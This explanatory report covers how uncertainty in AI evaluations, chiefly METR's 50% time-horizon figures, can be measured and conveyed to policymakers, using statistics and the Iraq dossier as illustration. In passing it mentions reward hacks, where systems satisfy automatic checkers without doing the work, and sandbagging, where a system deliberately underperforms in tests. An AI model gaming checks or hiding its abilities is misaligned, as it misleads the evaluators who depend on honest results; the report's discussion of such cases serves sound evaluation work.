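# Communicating uncertainty in AI evaluations and forecasts to non-specialist decision-makers

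## How a test result becomes a briefing, and where error enters

Governments and company boards make decisions about artificial intelligence (AI) using test results and predictions, which specialists produce and then condense into a page or a paragraph. Communicating uncertainty means telling the reader how far to rely on a figure, and why. It draws on statistics to measure the doubt about a number, and on psychology to understand how people use it. The reader is usually a *decision-maker*, a minister, official or board member who must act on the summary and has no training in producing the results behind it. In *Policy-Oriented AI Evaluations*, a talk about testing at the think tank RAND, Wei guessed that a policymaker may have a minute for a one-page summary, and complained that many evaluations yield a number with no explanation of what it means for risk.

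An *evaluation* is a test of what an AI system can do, usually a set of tasks and a rule for scoring them, such as programming problems with an automatic checker. Six steps lead from an evaluation to a decision, and error can enter at each one: someone chooses the tasks, a system attempts them, someone or something scores the attempts, a statistical model turns the scores into an estimate, an analyst summarises the estimate, and a reader forms a belief.

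### One number, from the tasks to the reader

The best-known number of this kind comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit. Its chart of AI progress reached Wall Street investors as well as researchers, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* The chart plots the *50% time horizon*, which is how long a task takes skilled humans when METR's analysis predicts that an AI system will succeed at it half the time. In spring 2026, METR's figure was about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a model Anthropic released that February.

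That figure began with a choice of tasks. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, lists software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as the main subjects. The tasks are self-contained, and a computer can check the answers. To measure task length, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times (for times of one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours). Where it has no reliable human times, it uses expert estimates or times from quality checks. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that many of the tasks are contrived and that the human sample is very small and consists of METR's own peers. METR accepts part of this. Its human testers know less about the task than someone doing the same work in a familiar job, so a "12-hour task" means 12 hours for a capable newcomer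 working on a self-contained problem. Every later step needs to keep this qualification, but most summaries omit it.

Next the system attempts the tasks. METR connects the model to software that gives it tools, adjusts the set-up on a small practice set, and then runs the model six independent times on each task, with limits on time and on the amount of text it may process in each run. A clumsy set-up, a tight limit or a broken task makes a system look weaker than it is. Scores can also be too high because of "reward hacks", runs in which the system satisfies the checking program without doing the work. METR searches for these with software and by hand, and human reviewers settle the final scores, but any hack they miss inflates the result.

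At this point there are only scores, about a thousand of them. To get a time horizon METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line for the probability of success as tasks grow longer. In its usual form, with task length on a logarithmic scale, one can write the curve as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time for the task, b sets how steeply success falls off, and h is the 50% time horizon. When t equals h the fraction t/h is 1 and the probability is one half. A stricter standard gives a much shorter horizon from the same curve: with b set to 1 for illustration, a system with h = 12 hours reaches 80% success only on tasks of 3 hours. The analysis can go wrong even when the scores are right. On March 3, 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, the device that restrains a fitted curve from following noise, and its published measurements changed although no system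 had done anything new.

The 12 hours is a *point estimate*, the analysis's single best guess. The *95% confidence interval* around it is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repetitions if its assumptions held. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, noted that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. It extends much further above the estimate than below because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, leaving few failures to limit how high the estimate could go. Lee concluded that the model was better than its predecessors, but that nobody could say by how much, so the apparent acceleration in progress might be real or a statistical artefact.

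People also extend such numbers into the future. A *forecast* is a statement of what an AI system will be able to do, or when, with a probability or range attached. For example, *i underestimated ai capabilities again*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a median of 24 hours for the longest 50% time horizon at the end of 2026, with a 20th percentile of around 15 hours and an 80th of around 40. The forecaster thus gave a 60% chance to the span from about 15 to 40 hours. This range looks like METR's interval, but METR's is calculated from test scores, whereas the forecaster's is a person's stated degree of belief and can only be as good as that person's judgement.

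An analyst then summarises the result in one line, writing that the model "can do 12 hours of work", and leaves out the interval, the 50% standard, the restriction to software tasks and the newcomer's pace. Readers may also misunderstand the line. METR's page has to correct the belief that a time horizon is how long an AI can work unattended. It measures the difficulty of a task, and AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. When METR added a later Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, to its chart in May 2026, alarmed posts spread on social media. Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that success half the time is not evidence of reliability, and that software tasks do not measure general intelligence. He was right on both points about what the chart measures, but the rise in the measured quantity is still real.

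### What one can be uncertain about

"Uncertain" can mean several things in this chain. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden et al., 2019) reviews practice across fields from forensics to climate science and proposes a framework for classifying uncertainty. The framework starts with the object of the uncertainty, which may be a fact, a number or a scientific hypothesis. The paper illustrates all three with a coin that someone has tossed and covered before anyone could look.

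Whether a coin shows heads is a matter of fact, and we naturally express doubt about it as a probability of ½. That number can itself be slightly uncertain. A coin that starts heads-up lands heads about 51% of the time when tossed, and a US penny spun on its edge reportedly lands heads only around 20% of the time. The number also assumes that the coin is ordinary. If a trickster supplied it, it may have heads on both sides, which would make the probability 1. How much to trust the assumption depends on what one knows about the situation, and that knowledge is hard to express as a number.

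METR's result has the same layers. The fact is whether a system honestly completed a particular task, the number is 12 hours, and the hypothesis is that human working time is a good guide to how hard a task is for an AI. That hypothesis holds only in part. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for the AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose across tasks that take people between about 2 and 30 minutes.

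The coin also illustrates the difference between chance and lack of knowledge. Before the toss, the outcome is a matter of chance, which specialists call aleatory uncertainty. Once the coin lies under the hand, the outcome is settled but the observer does not know it. This is epistemic uncertainty, the subject of the framework. The probability is ½ in both cases, so a reader cannot tell from the number alone which kind of uncertainty it describes.

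A 50% success rate is ambiguous in the same way. METR looked at how GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, performed on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. The model succeeded every time on around a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. For an official who wants to know whether the system can do one specific job, much of the uncertainty is about which group the job belongs to, and a few trial runs could resolve that. If the job is in the mixed group, more trials would only give a better estimate of the success rate.

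Van der Bles and colleagues also distinguish *direct uncertainty*, which is about the number itself, from *indirect uncertainty*, which is about the quality of the evidence behind it. METR's range of 5 to 66 hours expresses direct uncertainty. To illustrate the indirect kind, they use a court case in which an expert may put the odds of a chance DNA match at 1 in 10 million while the defence asks whether someone contaminated the sample. Adjusting the odds would not answer that question. The forecaster on the Effective Altruism Forum declined to take the 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 literally because the suite has far fewer very long tasks than short ones, and because the human times for the long ones are more often guesses. The width of METR's interval already reflects the shortage of long tasks, but it may not reflect the guesswork, since a confidence interval holds only under its assumptions.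 Indirect uncertainty therefore needs to be stated separately, and medicine and other fields have built scales for doing so.

The framework lists four sources of uncertainty: variation between samples or repeated measurements, inadequate measurement, limited knowledge of the underlying process, and disagreement among experts. In AI testing, the first two concern *data quality*, which is how sufficient and correct the tasks, attempts, human comparison times and scores behind a result are. Limited knowledge of the process appears in the *model structure*, the assumptions used to turn raw data into a claim, such as the shape of a fitted curve. Disagreement appears as *ensemble spread*, the differences among the answers that several models, analyses or forecasters give to the same question.

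### The doubt that perfect reasoning would leave

All of these are gaps in what anyone knows. People also make mistakes with what they do know, and in a finished briefing both problems can look the same, as a wrong figure or a range that is too narrow. To separate them, suppose that everyone who produced and read the number had reasoned without error from the evidence they had. The doubt that would remain is *uncertainty in the evidence*. *Bias in judgement* is the error this would remove, a systematic error in how people form, report or read an estimate, given the evidence they have.

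Even perfect reasoners would face a range of roughly 5 to 66 hours around the 12-hour estimate, because METR's suite lacked the long tasks needed to narrow it. But they would not remember the 12 hours and forget the range. They also would not let an earlier headline figure pull their estimate towards it (anchoring), or judge the system differently when they read that it fails half the time rather than succeeds half the time (framing).

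Nobody reasons perfectly, so the test needs a practical substitute. One can hold the evidence fixed and change the people, the order of their work or the wording they see. If the answers then shift in a consistent direction, the error comes from judgement. One can also keep the procedure fixed and collect more data or try a different curve. The test does not always give a clear answer, because choosing the tasks and the curve also takes judgement.

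Uncertainty in the evidence and bias in judgement need different remedies. Uncertainty calls for more data or other models, and until those arrive the decision-maker has to plan for the whole range. Bias calls for a changed procedure or presentation. METR's revision of its chart in November 2026 illustrates the difference. METR added tasks far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), an account of a report in MIT Technology Review. Longer tasks are the right remedy when a suite has too few hard tasks to set an upper limit on the estimate, though perhaps a temporary one. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe capabilities as "getting harder to measure" in the title of METR's own post on the work. MIT Technology Review also observed that people had often misinterpreted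 the original chart, and longer tasks do not help a reader who mistakes a time horizon for hours of unattended work. Better wording would help that reader, but it would not narrow the range.

### Warnings lost on the way: the Iraq dossier of 2002

The standard example of uncertainty being lost between analyst and reader comes from military intelligence. On September 24, 2002, the British government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, drawing on secret assessments by its Joint Intelligence Committee. After the 2003 invasion, the Iraq Survey Group searched the country and found no active weapons of mass destruction. The government set up an independent inquiry, the Butler Review, in 2004. According to van der Bles and colleagues, the review found no deliberate distortion, but it did find that expressions of uncertainty in the original assessments were missing from the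 public version or too faint in it. It judged this "a serious weakness".

The omitted warnings mainly concerned indirect uncertainty. In March 2002 the committee had described its intelligence as "sporadic and patchy", and on September 9 it wrote that intelligence "remains limited". The matching passages of the dossier said instead that secret sources provided a fuller picture and that the government could not publish all the detail for security reasons. *Iraq WMD assessments, July to September 2002*, a chapter in the Iraq Inquiry's report, quotes the Butler Review's view that members of the public may have inferred that the intelligence behind the judgements was firmer than it was. Experienced readers of the secret papers would have seen the warnings and allowed for them. The prime minister, Tony Blair, went further. The Iraq Inquiry records that he wrote in his foreword that the intelligence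 had "established beyond doubt" that Iraq was still producing chemical and biological weapons.

The dossier's claim that Iraq could deploy some chemical and biological weapons within 45 minutes lost its meaning in much the way that "12 hours" can. The underlying report was vague about which weapons it meant, and the government's analysts had taken it to mean battlefield munitions being moved from forward stores to military units. The dossier left out that interpretation. The Butler Review concluded that the committee should not have used the claim without stating what it believed the claim referred to.

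As well as missing warnings, the Butler Review found that analysts tended to infer that banned weapons programmes existed where the evidence left room for inference, and that they gave too little thought to alternative explanations. Analysts who reasoned perfectly would have corrected this bias and kept the warnings in, but they would still have lacked agents with first-hand knowledge of the programmes. Without better sources, most of their reports would still have rested on inference.

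It is harder to establish how much the omissions changed events. Van der Bles and colleagues write that they had a dramatic effect on opinion, and that people in Britain considered them key to making the war possible. But the Butler Review noted that readers at first found the dossier cautious and even dull, and that it drew more attention after the war than before. In the United States, a Senate committee similarly found that the October 2002 intelligence estimate had not adequately explained the uncertainties to policymakers. Those policymakers had security clearances, so secrecy cannot account for the failure.

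## Data quality: too few tasks, noisy measurements and faulty tests

Poor data weakens an AI evaluation, as poor sources weakened the Iraq assessments. The evaluation may have too few tasks, its measurements may be noisy, or a test may mark correct answers as wrong. Statisticians have good methods for dealing with small samples and rough ones for noise, but no formula detects a faulty test. A published margin of error therefore mostly reflects the sample size.

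### How far a score can move by chance

Suppose a system solves 120 out of 200 tasks, a score of 60%. The 200 tasks stand in for all the similar ones that the testers might have written, and a different 200 would have produced a somewhat different score. The usual starting point for measuring this is Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, who treats the questions in an evaluation as a random draw from an unlimited, unseen stock. The *standard error* is the typical distance between the score on one such draw and the score on the whole stock. For tasks that a system either passes or fails, it is

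SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the score and n the number of tasks. Here that is √(0.6 × 0.4/200), or 3.5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, about 7 points, so it runs from 53% to 67%.

This formula assumes that the tasks are independent. Test writers often break the assumption by asking several questions about one passage or setting variants of one programming problem. A system that misreads the passage may then get every question on it wrong. Miller's remedy is the *clustered standard error*, which adds a term to the variance (the standard error squared) for every pair of tasks in the same group. Suppose the 200 tasks come in 50 groups of four, with a correlation of 0.5 between results in the same group. The ordinary variance is 0.24/200 = 0.0012. Each task has three partners, which makes 600 pairs, counting each pair twice, and each contributes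 0.5 × 0.24 = 0.12 on average. Their sum, 72, divided by 200² is 0.0018. The total variance is therefore 0.0030, the same as for 80 independent tasks, so the standard error is 5.5 points and the margin grows to about 11.

| Number of tasks (score of 60%) | Margin if independent | Margin in groups of four, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | ±15 points | ±24 points |
| 200 | ±7 points | ±11 points |
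| 1,000 | ±3 points | ±5 points |

The correction can be large. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. When Miller analysed Anthropic models' results on it, correcting for clustering raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On another reading test, RACE-H, the increase was only about 10%, so a reader cannot guess the size of the correction from the number of questions.

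Briefings often compare two systems, and the difference between their scores has its own margin of error. When both systems have answered the same questions, Miller advises subtracting their scores question by question, which removes much of the chance variation in how hard the questions were. He illustrates this with two invented models. One leads by 3.1 points on a coding test of 164 problems, but the interval for the difference runs from 7.2 points ahead to 1.0 point behind. The other leads by 2.5 points on a mathematics test of 5,000 problems, and its smaller lead is better supported because the whole interval, from 1.2 to 3.8 points, is in its favor.

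Scores also vary by chance because language models usually choose their words partly at random. According to *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for these calculations, one model's scores on two runs can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Repeated attempts reduce this noise but cannot make up for a shortage of tasks. In an example of Miller's where tasks are spread evenly in difficulty from impossible to trivial, four attempts at each task halve the variance of the score, but even unlimited attempts would remove only two-thirds of it, because the rest comes from the choice of tasks.

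Most published results omit all this. *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* cites a count in which only 16% of 445 papers on benchmarks (standard evaluations for comparing systems) ran any statistical test. According to the post, developers also print error bars without a clear label. An official who has only the chart cannot tell whether the 3.5 in "60% ± 3.5" is one standard error, which would make the 95% margin about 7 points, or the 95% margin itself.

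### Small tests with a complicated structure

The formulas above also need a fair amount of data. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue that such methods suit benchmarks with thousands of examples but give inadequate estimates of uncertainty on small, specialised ones. Tests of advanced systems are often small because a single task can cost hundreds of dollars to run.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, later developed a method for such cases. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) uses the nested structure of evaluation data, in which attempts are grouped by task, tasks by topic, and topics by broader field. Its statistical model estimates all these levels together, so the results for each group inform the estimates for the others. If a system solves all five tasks on one topic, the estimate for that topic will still be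 below 100%, because it also depends on the system's results on neighbouring topics. The paper reports that such estimates stay stable with fewer than 20 data points. But the analyst has to state starting assumptions about the likely values and check that the computation has converged.

*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, a later paper, compared this method with three simpler ones. Methods that ignored the grouping gave biased estimates, which could make two AI models look different when they were not. Redrawing whole groups of tasks at random accounted for the grouping, but its estimates shifted substantially with the amount of data. The nested model's estimate of how much extra reasoning helps a system was four times less sensitive to the amount of data. The paper's code is part of the HiBayES package, so the comparison was not independent.

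The margin of error matters most when a rule depends on a threshold. Luettgau and colleagues imagine a policy that treats a model as a concern once it scores 25% on some test, and ask whether 24.9% is harmless and 25.1% risky. On a test of 200 tasks, one task changes the score by half a point and the margin of error around 25% is 6 points, so the two scores are practically the same. Luettgau and colleagues propose basing the decision on probability, for example by requiring action once the chance that the true rate exceeds 25% passes an agreed figure. Someone still has to choose that figure, based on how serious a mistake would be.

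### When every attempt fails

Tests for dangerous abilities often end without a single success. The observed success rate p is then 0, so the standard formula gives a standard error of 0 and a confidence interval of [0, 0], even though a few failures can't prove that the system will never succeed.

A better method is to find the highest true success rate at which a run of failures would still be plausible. If a system succeeds with probability p on each attempt, the chance of 20 independent failures is (1 − p)²⁰, which is 5% when p is about 0.14. So a system that fails all 20 attempts may still have a true success rate of about 14%. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts, so ruling out a rate of 1% takes about 300 failures in a row. Even a 1% rate may matter if people can keep trying, since 100 attempts at that rate give a 63% chance of at least one success.

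METR published a chart with this mistake. For its *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early that year, attempted 18 real tasks from two open-source software projects. METR reviewed 15 of the submissions by hand and found none that a project could accept without further work. The original chart showed this zero with an interval of zero width. METR replaced the chart on August 13, 2025, and noted at the foot of the page that the original "incorrectly showed a [0, 0] CI". The same calculation as before puts the upper limit for 0 out of 15 at about 18%. The success rate is therefore probably below one in five, but the original chart implied that it was exactly zero.

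### What a negative result can support

The 14% limit also applies only to the set-up that the testers used. *Elicitation* means drawing out what a system can do by writing better instructions, giving it tools, allowing more attempts or training it further. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, conclude that an evaluation can set a lower bound on capability but not an upper one. A genuine success proves that the system can do the task, but a system that fails might still succeed with better elicitation.

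The main example is CyberSecEval 2, a cybersecurity benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, initially exploited only 5% of the tested software flaws of one common type. The Naptime project then gave the same model better supporting software, and it exploited 71% of them on a single attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. Adding more test cases to the original test would only have narrowed the uncertainty interval around 5%.

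Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, express this one-sided error in a formula. They place dangers on a scale of severity and take the highest level that any test detects as the estimate, ŷ. If the system's true level is Y and tests above that level always fail, ŷ can never exceed Y. The chance that the estimate is no higher than some level y is

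P(ŷ ≤ y) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y to Y

where r(u) is the sensitivity of the tests at level u. When sensitivity is the same everywhere, the estimate falls short by about 1/r on average, so tests that are twice as sensitive halve the shortfall. If nobody has written tests above a certain level, r is zero there, and the shortfall grows with every further gain in capability. Real dangers do not line up neatly on one scale, and reward hacks can create false successes, so the model is more useful for the direction of the error than for its size.

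A negative result is still useful. Barnett and Thiergart accept that, where the worry is misuse by people, evaluators only need to be better than the potential attackers at eliciting the ability. If a skilled team with special access to a model fails, it can reasonably infer that amateurs would probably fail too, but it can infer much less about the intelligence service of a large state. The inference is also weaker for a system that acts on its own, which might use abilities the testers missed or deliberately underperform in the test (*sandbagging*). Barnett and Thiergart tentatively suggest that future systems may need less help from special tools, which would make elicitation easier. For now, a summary should state what the testers tried, as in "did not succeed in 20 attempts with standard tools", rather than say that the model "cannot" do the task, which a test can't establish.

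### Too few long tasks

The intervals for Claude Opus 4.5 and its successor, Opus 4.6, are both lopsided because there were too few long tasks. In a January 2026 note, METR put Opus 4.5's 50% time horizon at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The upper end is 4.2 times the estimate, and the estimate is 2.7 times the lower end.

METR calculates these intervals by *bootstrapping*, which simulates the role of chance in which tasks end up in the suite. A computer picks tasks at random from the existing suite, allowing repeats, until it has a new suite of the same size, and then recalculates the horizon. It repeats this many times, and the spread of the results gives the interval. For example, a suite might contain only three tasks longer than 8 hours, two of which the model failed. If the computer redraws those three, it will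 leave out both failures in one case out of 27. The model then has a perfect record on long tasks, so no failures on those tasks lower the fitted curve, and the estimated horizon rises sharply. With twelve long tasks and eight failures, the computer would leave out every failure only about once in half a million redraws.

METR's suite was closer to the first situation. METR reported in February 2026 that most of the tasks behind its original calculation took people 8 hours or less, so 20 hours was well beyond the lengths it had tested thoroughly. The suite also had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, and *How to game the METR plot* warned against drawing conclusions about national competition or research priorities from so few.

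Many results on shorter tasks support the lower end of the Opus 4.5 interval, whereas the upper end is only the highest value consistent with the limited data. METR said that it would be surprised if the model's horizon exceeded 20 hours. "It could be as much as 20 hours" would be a poor summary, because readers could mistake a lack of evidence for a hint of great ability. A revised suite in January 2026 helped somewhat, but METR conceded that even this version had relatively few tasks that the newest models could not do.

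### Human times and public tasks

A time horizon also depends on how long each task takes a person, which is only roughly known. In March 2026 METR estimated the error by comparing different people's times for the same task, and by comparing researchers' estimates with times that people recorded later. About 80% of single human timings were within a factor of 3 of the true task length, and about 80% of researchers' estimates were within a factor of 4. So a task that a researcher estimated at 8 hours might plausibly take anywhere from 2 to 32 hours. Averaging several people's times reduces the error, but this isn't possible for tasks that have only an estimate.

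These errors tend to inflate the time horizons of the strongest models rather than cancel out. The longest recorded task times are likely to include many overestimates, just as the top scorers in an exam include many who were lucky. A system credited with solving a 16-hour task may have solved one that takes 10 hours.

METR tried two corrections. The simpler one treated every task recorded as longer than 8 hours as an 8-hour task, which cut recent models' horizons by 10 to 15%. For the other, called SIMEX (simulate and extrapolate), METR added random errors to the task lengths, measured how much the horizon rose, and extrapolated the trend back to zero error. If extra noise equal to λ times the existing amount multiplies the horizon by e^(βλ), removing the existing noise means setting λ to −1, which multiplies the horizon by e^(−β). SIMEX reduced the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from 11 hours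 59 minutes to 7 hours 38 minutes, a fall of 36%.

That correction is very uncertain, because METR can test the effect of adding noise but not of removing it. When METR roughly doubled the noise, the horizon sometimes stayed the same and sometimes more than doubled. Overall, METR judged that a correction might lower the leading models' horizons by about 30%, but it could not rule out anything from 0 to 60%. For a 12-hour horizon, that gives a best guess of a little over 8 hours and a range of about 5 to 12. The noise made no substantial difference to the 50% horizon for models before Opus 4.5, so it may have made recent progress look faster than it was.

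About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and a model trained on them might recall the solutions instead of working them out. To check for this, METR also recalculated the time horizons using only private tasks. Most changed by 5 to 10%, in either direction, but the horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

The evidence that the model had seen the answers is weak. Almost all of the drop came from a handful of tasks in RE-Bench, a public set of machine-learning research problems. On one of them, Opus 4.5 had never succeeded and Opus 4.6 succeeded every time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, METR found no sign of memorised material in simple checks, and Opus 4.6 was also good at similar optimisation problems elsewhere. METR suspected that the drop mainly showed how much a few tasks can move the result. Testing the model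 on new, unpublished problems of the same type would better distinguish the two explanations, because memory could not explain equally good results on those.

### Faulty tests and what the interval leaves out

Sometimes tests pass work that is not ready to use. In METR's study of the 18 software jobs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's code passed all the tests written by the human developers in 38% of runs, give or take 19 percentage points. METR reviewed 15 submissions by hand. Four of them had passed those tests, but none of the four was ready to use. One was missing part of the core function, and all four lacked adequate tests of their own. METR estimated, very roughly by its own account, that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each one. The original jobs had taken the projects' own developers an average of 1.3 hours.

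The 38% was a correct count of tests passed, and was misleading only as a measure of whether the work was finished, which is what an employer would want to know. METR drew the same lesson for SWE-bench Verified, a well-known benchmark that also scores code by whether it passes tests. The best models were scoring 70 to 75% on it in 2025, but METR thought it unlikely that they could fully resolve 75% of real software requests. The two projects in METR's study have unusually high standards, so the gap between passing tests and finishing the work may be smaller elsewhere.

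METR's reviewers also found several runs in which the system had located the human developer's solution online. They excluded these runs because, if copying counted as skill, the score would no longer be a safe lower bound on the system's ability.

A test can also have the opposite fault and reject correct work, perhaps because it requires a detail that the instructions never mentioned. Suppose that 20 of 200 tasks have such a test and that a system can solve 60% of the tasks, whether or not their tests are faulty. It will score about 54%, with an interval from 47% to 61%, which just includes the true 60%. If the testers expand the suite to 2,000 tasks with the same proportion of faults, the interval shrinks to between 52% and 56% and excludes the true figure, so the result is more precise but also more misleading.

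A published interval does not account for errors in the recorded data, because the method that produces it treats those data as correct. METR's bootstrap resamples groups of related tasks, then tasks, then attempts, but it keeps the recorded task lengths and scores, so a good answer that a faulty test rejected still counts as a failure whenever it is drawn. METR also states that its interval does not include the noise in task lengths. The interval does cover the effect of which tasks happen to be in the suite, which is often a factor of two in each direction and which METR considers the main source of uncertainty in its results. Someone has to read the tasks and submissions to find the faults, as METR's reviewers did, and a summary should state whether anyone has.

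## Model structure: when the answer depends on the assumptions

Better data would remove the faults described so far, but an estimate such as a 12-hour time horizon also depends on assumptions. Analysts have to assume that success on the tasks is evidence of the ability they claim, that a curve of a certain shape describes how success falls as tasks get longer, and, for a forecast, that a past trend will continue. The usual confidence interval is calculated as if all three were true. Analysts can check them by changing one assumption, keeping the data the same, and seeing how far the answer moves.

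### Whether the test supports the claim

Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers, recommends asking what is being claimed, what was tested, and whether the two match. Its main example is GPQA, a respected science benchmark that people often cite as proof that AI systems can reason in general. Because the test is a set of science questions, a high score supports the narrower claim that the system answers such questions correctly.

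The guide distinguishes a *criterion*, which a test can measure directly, such as accuracy in arithmetic, from a *construct*, an abstract quality that no test measures directly, such as intelligence. If a system does arithmetic accurately, people can reasonably use it as a calculator, but they have learned very little about whether it is intelligent.

A time horizon is close to a criterion when it refers only to METR's own tasks. Saying "The model can do 12 hours of work" turns it into a construct, for which the evidence is much weaker. In a January 2026 note, a METR researcher who was a main author on the original time-horizon paper wrote that horizons differ between fields by orders of magnitude. METR had found that horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a system operates a computer by looking at the screen.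 If that ratio held for a model with a 12-hour software horizon, its horizon for such tasks would be about 7 to 18 minutes. The claim can also fail within software. OpenAI found no correlation between what a freelance programming job paid and how often a model succeeded at it, although pay should be a fair guide to the hours involved, and the METR researcher did not know why.

Part of the explanation may be how METR's tasks differ from ordinary work. METR itself listed the differences, and Witkin quotes the list in his critique. The tasks are scored automatically, involve no other people or AI systems, rarely limit resources and rarely attach serious consequences to mistakes. METR's November 2026 update included tasks that depend more on judgement. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse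 than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Companies have begun to publish results from real work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses internal data from Google and OpenAI to estimate the length of task at which their systems succeed 80% of the time. The estimates are about 9 minutes for Google and, after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and broken tools, about 16 minutes for OpenAI. The task lengths extrapolated from benchmarks were 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI.

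The gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain. An expert may finish a task up to ten times faster than the capable newcomers whose times set METR's task lengths, which could account for much of the difference. The benchmark figures in the comparison are also estimates, based on a rule of thumb that the time horizon doubles with every five points on a general index of AI capability. Nobody had checked that rule for models in this range. The longest 80% horizon that Naam takes from METR's own chart, for Claude Mythos Preview, is 4 hours, or 15 times the OpenAI figure.

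*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) points out that when an AI system fails a test, the result is reassuring only if the dangerous task requires the tested skill. If there is another way to cause the same harm, the system may still be dangerous. The paper proposes that regulators make developers publish and justify assumptions like this one, that outside experts review them, and that regulators halt development where the justification is inadequate. It acknowledges that many of the assumptions cannot be justified at present, so the full rule would stop a great deal of work. Publishing the assumptions would be useful even if regulators had no power to halt development.

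### The curve behind the horizon

METR models the probability p that a system completes a task as

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

This is another form of the S-shaped curve from the start of the report, where β is the slope, t is the human time and h is the 50% time horizon. Because the formula uses logarithms, only the ratio of t to h matters. Halving a task from 8 hours to 4 therefore has the same effect as halving one from 8 minutes to 4, except that the two tasks start at different points on the curve. The function σ converts the result into a probability.

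A computer searches for the values of h and β that make the recorded successes and failures most probable. METR weights each task by one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so a family of 20 similar tasks counts about 4.5 times as much as a single unrelated task, rather than 20 times.

Setting p to 0.8 and solving for t gives the horizon at the stricter standard:

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

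With h = 12 hours and β = 0.6, the exponent is 1.67 and (1/4)^1.67 is about 0.099, so the 80% horizon is about 1 hour 11 minutes. METR's fit for Claude Opus 4.6 gave roughly the same result.

METR calculates the 80% horizon from the same two numbers as the 50% horizon rather than measuring it separately. If a system improves only on very hard tasks, the fitted curve may flatten, and the 80% horizon may then fall even though the system has not become worse at any task.

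Failures on easy tasks have a similarly odd effect on the fit. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but AI systems occasionally fail them. If the curve gives a system a 99.9% chance of success on a task and the system fails, that one failure worsens the fit as much as ten failures on tasks where the curve gave it a 50% chance. A flatter curve fits better because it allows for a few such failures, but it still has to match the results on medium-length tasks. The table shows two curves that agree on 6-hour tasks.

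| | Flatter curve (β = 0.6) | Steeper curve (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 6-hour tasks | 60% | 60% |
| 50% horizon | about 11 h 50 min | 9 h |
| 80% horizon | about 1 h 10 min | 2 h 15 min |

METR confirmed the effect by changing every Opus 4.6 result on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a success and fitting the curve again. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, and the 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than 2 hours. The altered results were strictly better than the real ones, but anyone who saw only the headline 50% figure would have concluded that the model was weaker. Other models' 50% horizons changed little. Opus 4.6 was more sensitive because it was closest to the limit of METR's suite, which had no tasks longer than 30 hours to constrain the far end of the curve.

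The regularisation mistake that METR corrected in March 2026 also flattened the curves. Its software had subtracted a penalty proportional to β² from the measure of fit, which favoured small slopes. A flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length for strong systems and at a shorter one for weak systems, which fail most of the tasks. The mistake therefore made progress look somewhat faster than it was. Correcting it lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier models.

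Unlike the penalty, which was an error, the choice of a logistic curve is a matter of opinion, so METR tried eleven other methods on the same results. One used a single slope for all AI systems. Another capped the chance of success at 99.5%, so that a failure on a trivial task would be less surprising. The simplest assumed almost nothing about the curve's shape and took the average success rate on tasks of similar length. For Opus 4.6, the estimates from reasonable methods varied by a factor of about 1.5 at the 50% standard and about 2 at the 80% standard. Most of the alternatives put the 50% horizon below the published 12 hours, by as much as 35% (about 8 hours).

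To see which curve predicts best, METR used *cross-validation*. It left out one family of tasks, fitted each curve to the rest, predicted the results on the missing family, and repeated this for every family. The single-slope curve had the smallest errors, and METR's published figures imply that it puts Opus 4.6 at about 8 hours 20 minutes. Several other curves, including the original logistic curve, predicted about equally well, so the test does not rule out 12 hours. Cross-validation also measures accuracy across the whole suite, where most tasks are much shorter than 12 hours, so a curve can do well on it and still be wrong about where success falls to 50%.

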